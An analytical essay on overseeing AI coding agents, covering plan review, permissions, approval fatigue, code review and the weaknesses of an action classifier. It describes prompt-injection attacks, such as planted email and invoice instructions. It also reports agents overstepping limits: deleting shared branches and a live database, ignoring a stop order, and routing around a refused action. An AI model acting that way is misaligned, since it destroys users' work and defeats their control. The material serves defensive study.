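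Exploring alone didn't make the agents good at asking questions. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information and 39% when it had to decide what to ask. On the software tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. Trinh and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent had to resolve every gap in the information to succeed, which makes the drop steeper than it would be in everyday work.

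The best time for an agent to ask questions is probably after it has looked at the material and before it has changed anything. This would reconcile the findings that favour asking before the work with those that suggest agents need to start before they can ask. In SWE-Clar, the agents could read the client's files before and between their questions but couldn't yet write code. In Ambig-SWE, the Claude Sonnet models also tended to explore the code before asking, and Claude Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much from about four questions per problem as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. A user can enforce this timing by giving the agent read-only access until its questions are settled.

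That would have suited the branch case, because the agent had already listed the branches on the shared server and had enough information to ask whether the user meant those too.

Asking too many questions is also a problem. According to *CONTRA* (2026), methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. ClarifyGPT instead writes several candidate programs and asks about the points where they behave differently, but many of its questions are unnecessary. Training before release can help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a fairly small model for asking relevant questions, and it got better at both asking questions and finishing tasks. The gains carried over between databases and software.

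### Reviewing the plan

In a plan review, the agent studies the task, writes down the steps it proposes and waits. The user can approve the plan, change it or send it back. A misunderstanding is easier to correct at this point because the agent hasn't yet acted on it. Users can also learn things from a plan that neither they nor the agent thought to ask about. For example, a user who had never considered the shared server would learn that the task affects it if the plan included "delete 14 branches on the shared server".

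The plan has to be that specific to help, but the user may skim a plan that lists every command because it takes so long to read. For long tasks, the agent can't write a complete list, because later steps depend on what it finds in earlier ones.

Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic took this gap as a sign that people examine plans more closely. They may well do so, but closer examination doesn't necessarily mean that plan review catches more errors.

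A plan gives users more to object to than a single prompt because it contains many steps. Suppose a user dislikes 3% of individual steps, in plans and prompts alike, and rejects any plan that contains a step they dislike. If the steps are independent, the chance that they reject a 16-step plan is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. The same level of scrutiny could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures. This is only an illustration, since real plans vary in length and their steps aren't independent, but it shows that the raw gap is weak evidence of a difference in scrutiny.

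People also reject plans without having found a mistake, because they've changed their minds, prefer a different method or have just remembered another requirement. The users who ask for plans may be more careful than average, or save plan review for difficult work. Anthropic's figures don't show how many rejected plans would have caused harm, or how many approved plans did.

A fair comparison would plant known errors in both plans and prompts and count how many each kind of review catches. Experiments that vary how much users take part in planning and in execution come closer to this than rejection counts. There is still a decent argument for plan review that doesn't depend on the 39%. A plan exposes a misunderstood goal at the stage when correcting it helped most in the experiments by Gulati and colleagues.

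### What the agent can reach

Permissions limit an agent even if it ignores its instructions or departs from its plan, as long as something outside the agent enforces them. The guiding principle is least privilege, an old idea in computer security that a program should have only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that fixes spelling on a website needs to edit the site's text but doesn't need the customer database.

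A sandbox applies this principle to a whole environment. For instance, the agent works in an isolated copy of a project with no internet connection, so a mistaken deletion affects only the copy. The protection depends on how complete the isolation is. If someone puts a working password for the live database inside the sandbox, the agent can use it.

Spending limits cap the money, computing time or number of actions an agent can use. They help because the user doesn't have to predict what will go wrong. An agent that gets stuck in a loop or orders the same item repeatedly will eventually hit the cap. But a limit won't stop a single destructive command, such as deleting a branch, because it uses almost none of the budget.

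Allow-rules are narrower and more flexible. A user might let the agent run the project's tests without asking but still require it to ask before doing anything else. A good rule covers a specific action that is harmless however the agent uses it.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval of individual actions, and 14 let users write policies. The products started with very different restrictions. Aider, a coding agent, had no sandbox, while OpenAI's Codex ran in a container without network access. Wang and colleagues found no product that used a model to check actions against the user's intent, but Anthropic's action classifier now does this by default for many users.

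Many of the written policies were weaker than they looked. Claude Code and Cursor, another coding tool, let users put rules in a text file that the agent reads. Wang and colleagues point out that these rules work only if the agent complies, and that an attack on the agent can undermine its compliance. Writing "never touch the production database" in that file only instructs the agent, while removing its database password would change its permissions.

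Some combinations of permissions are much riskier than others. In October 2025, Meta published the "Agents Rule of Two", a rule of thumb for limiting the risk from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. If the task needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

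If an email assistant reads messages from strangers, can search the user's private mail and can send replies, a stranger could email it instructions to send that private mail to them. Removing any one of these three properties prevents this particular theft. But useful assistants often need all three, in which case the rule relies on a human supervisor. The rule also has little to do with overeager actions. The agent that deleted the remote branches had access to a sensitive system and the power to change it, but no attacker had planted anything for it to read, so it could have followed the Rule of Two and still deleted them.

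### A policy written from the request

Least privilege is difficult to apply to agents because the right permissions change with every task. An assistant needs permission to send email if the user says "email Alice an update", but not if the user says "summarise my unread emails". A policy loose enough for both tasks lets the assistant send email during the second one, which an attacker could exploit, and nobody wants to write a new policy for each request.

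*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes the policy and ordinary code enforces it. Each time the agent tries to use a tool, the code checks the tool's name and settings against the policy's rules. If no rule allows the call, the code blocks it and tells the agent why.

In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email:

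1. The policy-writing model sees only the user's request and the available tools. Its first policy allows a single action, searching for an email with that sender and subject.
2. The to-do list turns out to ask for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model proposes to add permission to read recent emails, look up the user's Slack name and post a message.
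3. Once the agent has found the Slack name, the model narrows the last permission so that messages can go only to that name.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent falls for it and tries to send the email. No rule allows this, so the code blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

In both the second and fourth steps, text that the agent has just read gives it a reason to request more permissions, and a language model might misjudge which reason is genuine. Progent doesn't rely on that judgement. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that it allows nothing the old one didn't. The code applies narrowings automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval.

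An SMT solver makes the comparison by searching for a call that P′ would allow and P would not. This kind of program checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. No language model is involved, so a cleverly worded email can't influence the result. Between approvals, the successive policies satisfy A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …, which means the agent can lose permissions but can't gain any.

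Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated prompt-injection attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. Agents using Progent completed users' own tasks about as often as undefended agents, with a slight drop for some models. By contrast, Shi and colleagues say that CaMeL, an earlier system that also takes its plan from the trusted request, requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful.

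Those main results assume a careless user, because the tests approved every expansion automatically. On AgentDojo, the first policy without updates reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this person made far fewer decisions than someone who approves each action.

These results may not hold everywhere. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the concern that malicious text could lead Progent's updates to relax its limits. The solver would flag such a change as an expansion, but a person would still have to reject it, and Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. The policy-writing model can also leave out important rules. Wang and colleagues mention a different system, AgentSpec, whose automatically generated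 rules covered only about 71% of the constraints they should have. In the ASB tests, some attacks got through because the harmful tools had names and descriptions much like those of legitimate ones.

For overeager actions, the bigger difficulty is that Progent relies on the user's request to determine what to allow. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous task can produce a policy that is too broad. Given "clean up old branches", the model writing the policy would have to allow some deletions, and it could easily misread the request the same way the agent did. The 1.0% figure applies to attacks, and there is no matching figure for misunderstandings.

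Progent's rules work well for a tool with clear settings, such as the recipient of a message. But a coding agent does much of its work through a shell, which accepts nearly any command as text, so it's much harder to write a rule that separates safe commands from dangerous ones.

### How permissions widen

Users of coding agents often don't try to separate them. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts a general-purpose interpreter, such as Python. Anthropic considers these rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files, read passwords or send data over the internet. If both figures are shares of all users, as they appear to be, almost everyone who made a rule made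 one with no real limit. The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

In addition, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed entirely. This figure is harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't separate sandboxed sessions from the rest. Someone who turns off the checks inside a well-built sandbox may be safer than someone who leaves them on but clicks through them on a laptop full of company files.

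Permissions mostly expand over time. A broad rule immediately stops the prompts that interrupt the user, while any harm it causes may come months later, when the user has forgotten the rule exists, or may never come. Deleting an old rule brings no visible benefit. Wang and colleagues call this expansion scope creep, and they found no product in their survey with a principled way to shrink permissions again.

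They give the example of Replit, whose coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025. They attribute the incident to an over-broad configuration that let the agent write to live systems during a development task. Whoever chose such a setting may have had a good reason at the time, but the permission also applies to later tasks.

One remedy would be for allow-rules to expire when the task ends, so that users have to renew any they want to keep. When the action classifier is on, Anthropic's Claude Code instead ignores allow-rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. The rules apply again if the user switches to another mode. Anthropic is using a product default to override a decision that users made at launch. This probably makes most users safer, but it also means that a rule in the settings file doesn't always do what the user expects.

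### When the agent must come back

Permissions work best for limits that code can check. Many of the things a user cares about are vaguer than that, and Baum and colleagues try to make room for them. They propose that the user write what they call a normative agenda, a structured statement of the conditions under which the agent may act. It has four kinds of content:

- Purposes: what the agent should pursue, and which aims come first if they conflict.
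- Authorisation boundaries: which actions, tools, data and people are within its scope.
- Considerations: the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case.
- Escalation triggers: the conditions under which it must stop and hand the decision to a person.

Their main example is a secretary agent that works for the head of a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and turns down low-priority requests, taking dozens of these actions an hour. If she had to approve each one, the agent would save her little or no time.

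Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a taken slot or a topic that seems minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the people it turns away are students who want supervision. The head of the group would object strongly to this pattern because she regards mentoring as central to her job, even though the agent hasn't broken any rule and nobody who looked at a single refusal would see a problem. In the same way, the agent might send an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each with a fair reason to see it, until confidential work is circulating widely.

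More rules wouldn't fully solve this, because the agent's user can't list every exception in advance. For example, the agent might have standing permission to turn down unsolicited media requests, which is reasonable unless the journalist is also one of the group's long-standing collaborators. Baum and colleagues therefore want the agent to treat most of the agenda as reasons that other reasons can outweigh, and they expect the user to revise the agenda as she reads the record of the agent's actions.

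They describe four ways this can fail. In a specification failure, the user leaves out something important, as when she never mentions mentoring. In a translation failure, the agenda is adequate but the system can't represent it properly, so "protect time for students" might become a crude keyword filter. In a compliance failure, the agent doesn't follow the agenda while it runs. In an inspection failure, nobody compares the agent's record with the agenda, either because the user doesn't bother or because the record is unreadable.

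The distinction matters in practice because each type of failure needs a different fix, often by a different person. Better wording fixes a specification failure but not a compliance failure, which mostly the developer has to fix. Baum and colleagues also use the four types to determine who is accountable for the resulting harm.

Nobody has shown that people with an agenda oversee agents better than people with a short prompt and tight permissions. Baum and colleagues recognise two serious risks. Writing and revising the agenda takes time the user was hoping to save, and an organisation can produce agendas and inspection records that satisfy auditors but change nothing. They also cite evidence that language models handle neatly packaged ethical cases well but struggle to pick out the morally relevant details in messy ones, as an agent managing an inbox would have to do.

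Escalation triggers are the part that a user can most easily adopt today, but some kinds are much more dependable than others. Baum and colleagues include triggers that make the agent hand over when it is unsure. These require the agent to recognize its own uncertainty, which agents often failed to do in the experiments by Trinh and colleagues, where they carried on confidently with a wrong assumption. Triggers that code can detect avoid this weakness, such as a request for a new permission in Progent, a payment above a set amount, or any deletion on a shared server. But they will miss the slow drift in the secretary example unless somebody also counts refusals by type of correspondent and has thought to include students as a type.

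Any trigger also needs someone to respond to it. If an agent running overnight reaches a deletion while the user is asleep, it can wait until the user wakes up, skip the step or go ahead. The user should choose one of these options at launch, because the agent will have nobody to ask overnight.

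## During the run: people who approve, interrupt and review

People can oversee a running agent by approving its actions one at a time, by watching and interrupting, or by reviewing the result at the end. A permission prompt shows one proposed command, often with a short description, and the agent waits for an answer. Someone who watches sees a scrolling record of the agent's reasoning, its commands and their output while the agent keeps working. A reviewer sees what the agent has produced, which for a coding agent is usually a diff listing the lines it added and removed.

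In the branch case, a permission prompt would have shown the delete command before it ran. Someone watching would have seen it at about the moment it ran. A reviewer who read only the diff would have missed the deletion, because deleting a branch doesn't change any code.

Many users combine these methods. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. About 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, 52% said they check the result after the agent finishes, and about 40% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring.

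### The planted command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a controlled test of whether people catch a dangerous command in a permission prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment used only for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

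Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, a miss rate of 86.4%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic's action classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including nearly all of those the testers refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because a wrong answer couldn't destroy anything of theirs, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer connected to a live database would probably refuse more often, but the refusal rate would have to nearly quadruple for people to catch even half of such commands.

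The swap could have biased the result in either direction. The planted command probably had little to do with the agent's earlier work, which should have made it easier to notice, but testers may have mistaken it for a glitch in the study.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to swap it in. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest, part of the fall is due to that difference rather than fatigue. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in these sessions, so readers can compare their miss rates but not their false alarm rates.

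Anthropic found a difference in the same direction in real sessions from May and June 2026, where users had something to lose. Its safety systems had flagged all these sessions for review, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. The two groups of users may have differed in other ways, since this wasn't an experiment, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

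Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of coding agents, accepted the case against constant approvals in a blog post that August, but pointed out that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### Why people say yes

Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, but this doesn't prove they are careless, because most commands are harmless. The testers' results are more worrying. After 50 prompts, they refused only about 5% of clearly dangerous commands, little more than the 3% of ordinary prompts that users refuse. Comparing two different groups is rough, but it suggests that by then the content of a command had little effect on whether testers approved it.

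Repetition is the obvious explanation. Wang and colleagues note that one request to Claude Code, such as "refactor the authentication module", can trigger dozens of approval prompts. They compare this to browser warnings about insecure connections, which users click through more than 90% of the time.

In the survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" as the requests kept looking alike. Another said they would read nothing if they had three hours left to deliver something.

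About 77% of respondents said they check requests more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. These answers suggest that users would examine a dangerous command closely, yet most of Anthropic's testers approved one. The most likely reason is that people describe what they do when they notice a risk, and a tired user may not notice. The survey also relied on volunteers, many of whom probably had strong views about permissions.

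People who are careful about an agent's code aren't necessarily careful about its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and face more prompts, but the result still casts doubt on whether warning people about the danger would be enough.

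### What the prompt leaves out

Even an attentive user can only judge what the prompt shows. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. They give the example of a project that depends on software in which an attacker has hidden malicious code. The agent asks to run "cargo build", a routine command that compiles a program, and the user approves. The build then reads the user's private login key and changes their command-line settings, though nothing in the prompt hinted at either.

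Small mistakes can also do serious damage. In one of the reports, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" normally stands for that directory on the command line.

Some actions are harmful only because of an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A note from a supplier contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. To spot the problem, the user would have to know what went into the file several steps earlier.

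### Bainbridge's irony

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about what the system is doing. The operator is therefore least prepared to take over in the rare, difficult cases where help is most needed.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents also erodes the skills people need to oversee them. A developer who delegates most of their programming gets less practice at the work they have to judge, and a beginner may never learn it.

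They also describe how poor oversight could affect the agents. If a developer trains its next model partly on users' approvals, a tired user's approval of a fluent plan counts as a success, and the model learns to write plans that are confident and easy to skim. Salerno and colleagues raise a related concern about products that learn a user's permission preferences from past decisions, since repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than preference.

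The argument is plausible, but the size of the effect on people who oversee agents is uncertain. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other kinds of automation, from people who used language models to write essays, and from developers' descriptions of their own work. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way.

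Loss of skill can't explain the fall within Anthropic's sessions, because people don't forget in one sitting what a dangerous command looks like. Fatigue or habit seems more likely. Breaks and task rotation might help with those, but preserving skill requires regular practice without the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend all three.

### Does asking less often help?

If people stop reading prompts because there are too many, the natural remedy is to send fewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

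One group approved or denied every action. A second group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. In the third group, a model let some actions through and referred the others to the user.

The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the people who set them blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and then mostly said yes. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, so careless "allow" rules caused little of the drop. Participants in the group with the model each saw ten prompts, including all seven overreaching actions, and blocked 54% of the overreach, compared with 60% in the group that decided everything.

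So cutting the number of prompts did not make people more careful. But 18 actions are too few to produce the kind of decline Anthropic saw after 50 prompts, and the experiment can't show whether fewer prompts would help someone at the end of a long day. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. The experiment is stronger evidence that users won't settle most decisions in advance, even when they have the chance.

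### Showing effects and whether they can be undone

Improving prompts might help more than reducing their number. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers equally among four versions of the prompt and gave each volunteer 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
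| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. It leaves the user to judge whether this breaks their rule, and displays their own words at the top of the screen so they can compare.

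Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further benefit of organising it around the effect is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last version than with the one before it (95% interval: 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of these versions.

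Half the requests these volunteers saw were harmful, so they had good reason to stay suspicious, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one harmful request among dozens. The better prompts might therefore work less well in ordinary work, where users have learned to expect nothing wrong.

Prompts with fuller explanations also take longer to read. At the median speeds in the table, 50 short prompts would take about 14 minutes, and 50 with the fullest explanation would take about 28. Few people will put up with that all day, so a product that explains effects also needs to ask less often.

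Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts should state whether an action can be undone, and how. Irreversible actions could then get a stronger warning or a second confirmation. This would have suited the branch case, since deleting a local branch that the user has already merged is very different from deleting the only copy of a colleague's work. Salerno and colleagues haven't tested the idea, but the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected suggest the distinction matters. Among cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered from the damage, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

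Zhong and colleagues also built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. The user can judge the changes to files instead of guessing what commands will do. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users had to respond less often. But YoloFS covers only files on the user's machine, so it wouldn't have protected the branches on the shared server.

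Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring reviewers' attention directly by occasionally planting known errors in an agent's output. This is much like Anthropic's experiment, but the organisation would do it routinely and give reviewers who missed an error a break or more training. An organisation would learn far more from this than from an approval rate. They admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

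### Watching and breaking in

Interruption works best for mistakes that unfold slowly, since a quick action such as a single delete command usually finishes before anyone can react. The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed stepped in when an agent had misunderstood the task, chosen an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. These problems can become visible over several minutes, and stopping the agent early prevents further wasted work.

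A stop order also has to work. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to.

The person watching an agent has a lot to read. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67% of respondents said they check the agent's reasoning, logs or record of actions, but 42% sometimes skim or skip the reasoning because they are short of time, tired or faced with too much of it. One interviewee said that following the reasoning too closely turned them from someone who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". The same person couldn't tell what helper agents were doing when several worked at once. The displayed reasoning may also be misleading, because it doesn't always reflect what drove the agent's actions.

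People can replace some approvals by watching the agent work. Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically than new users do, but they also interrupt more often. This may be sensible when the work is easy to reverse, because someone following the agent's general direction can catch a misunderstanding that no single approval prompt would reveal.

When a user refuses an action, the agent may look for another way to finish the task. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and used a different method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that method respected the refusal. Users often want the agent to find an alternative, such as a way to finish without a password file. But someone who refuses access to a password may mean that the agent shouldn't use the password at all, and the usual "deny" button doesn't let them specify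 whether they are refusing only that action or any use of the password. Salerno and colleagues want products to offer both choices.

### Reviewing twice as much code

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague can read and comment on before the change is merged. Agents make pull requests much easier to write, but they don't give reviewers more time to read them.

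*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached that goal after ten months, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

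The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that reviewers commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about 50%. Over the same period, AI review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

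The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while roughly doubling their approvals without comments. If the percentages apply to the same months as the totals, the company ended up with about 1.7 times as many commented reviews as before, but about nine times as many pull requests with no human review (32% of 3.1 times the volume, compared with 11% of the original volume). On these figures, most of the extra pull requests received no comments from a human reviewer.

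The effect on quality is less clear. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse. But He and colleagues point out that this measure leaves out undiscovered defects, failures in live systems and code that will be hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on coding tools. Another company might have slowed down instead of approving more pull requests with less reading.

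The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests in the public code of AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use received a formal review from another person, and this rate held steady. The rate for detectably AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. A relatively small number of prolific contributors may therefore account for much of the gap.

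Reviewers may also grow used to agents' work over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents in open-source projects. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so these reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

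Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation for the trend, partly because the people who approved more also commented less. But reviewers who find fewer faults will also comment less, however carefully they read. The agents received updates during the study, and the study did not directly measure the quality of their code, so the trend could reflect less careful reviewing or better code.

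### Evidence for the reviewer

Reviewers already use AI to cope with the volume. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes to focus on. So it is important to know whether a tool can find the decisions that deserve a person's attention.

Sun and colleagues built a method for this, called the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. It works in three steps:

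1. Ordinary code collects pieces of evidence from the agent's files or from the record of its run, and keeps a pointer to where each came from.
2. The code groups the evidence into behaviours and links related ones. For a run, each behaviour combines what the user asked, what the agent did and how it responded.
3. A language model reads the organised evidence, picks out decisions that the user should check and points to the supporting passages.

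For example, an agent asked to evaluate an AI model might write code that accepts answers similar to the expected one, although the instructions called for an exact match. The program would still run and might pass its tests, but the scores would no longer measure exact matches. The tool should flag the change to the reviewer and show the line of code responsible.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 100 real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something the agent did. They cut each record off before the objection and asked eight models to find the decision the user should check. Seven of the eight did better with the graph. The best score with the graph was only about 0.52 out of 1, barely above the best score of 0.51 without it, but some of the weaker models improved much more.

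These scores measure how well models find decisions, and a person still has to judge those decisions. A reviewer with a short list of doubtful choices and links to the evidence should have an easier job than one with a thousand-line log. But the reviewer has to remember that the list is incomplete, especially if the tool has been right many times.

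## During the run: automated checks, stops by the agent, and undo

Software can check every action an agent takes without tiring, and it can keep copies of whatever the agent changes. The best-documented automated check is auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which an action classifier handles most approvals. Anthropic designed it mainly for people who had turned permission prompts off.

### How auto mode decides

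If the user has written a rule that forbids an action or requires a prompt for it, Anthropic applies that rule before anything else. Auto mode then sorts the other actions into three groups:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions covered by the user's narrower allow-rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead. The programmer can review them later with version control, and checking each one would slow down routine work.
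3. Everything else goes to the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project folder and tasks that the agent hands to helper agents.

The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage processes the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

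The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because a fluent agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision, and withholds the tools' output because an attacker could plant instructions there. When Anthropic tested the classifier with both included, it was worse at spotting overeager actions. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed fewer overeager actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

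A drawback of this design is that if the agent tries to cancel a computing job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent found in a list from one it made up.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method rather than a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and hands over to the user. If the agent is running from a script with nobody to ask, the run ends.

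In the branch case, the delete command is a shell command, so it would go to the classifier. Anthropic says the classifier would block it.

### The 17% miss rate

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions in March 2026.

| Actions tested | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
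| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can cancel a block but can't add one, so it lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate.

The set has only 52 actions, so a 17% miss rate means that the classifier allowed about nine of them. The 95% confidence interval for nine out of 52 is about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% figure doesn't match a whole number of misses, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic doesn't explain it, though it could be an average over repeated runs. The rise between the stages comes from only five or six actions.

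The 52 actions aren't a random sample either, because they come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which might be harder for the classifier to detect as well.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent overwrites the history of a shared branch. The action is related to the request, but the user didn't ask to overwrite anything. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every rewording it tried outweighed the benefits.

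The agent makes the same mistake. A request vague enough to mislead the agent can also mislead the classifier, so the two are likely to fail together more often than independent checks would.

### Most blocks are probably false alarms

A false alarm rate of 0.4% sounds tiny, but what it means in practice depends on how rare harmful actions are. Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. This number is an assumption, and the real one will vary with the user and the task. Out of a million actions that reach the classifier:

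| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 83 | about 4,000 |
| Allowed | 17 | about 995,900 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

About 2% of the blocks (83 of roughly 4,083) are correct. In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of blocks that are correct is *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]. If 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, this share would rise to about 17%.

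A person who had to review every block would therefore see about 48 false alarms for each real one, and would probably start approving the blocked actions out of habit. This is a good reason to send blocks back to the agent first. The agent can then usually resolve a false alarm with one retry, without involving the user.

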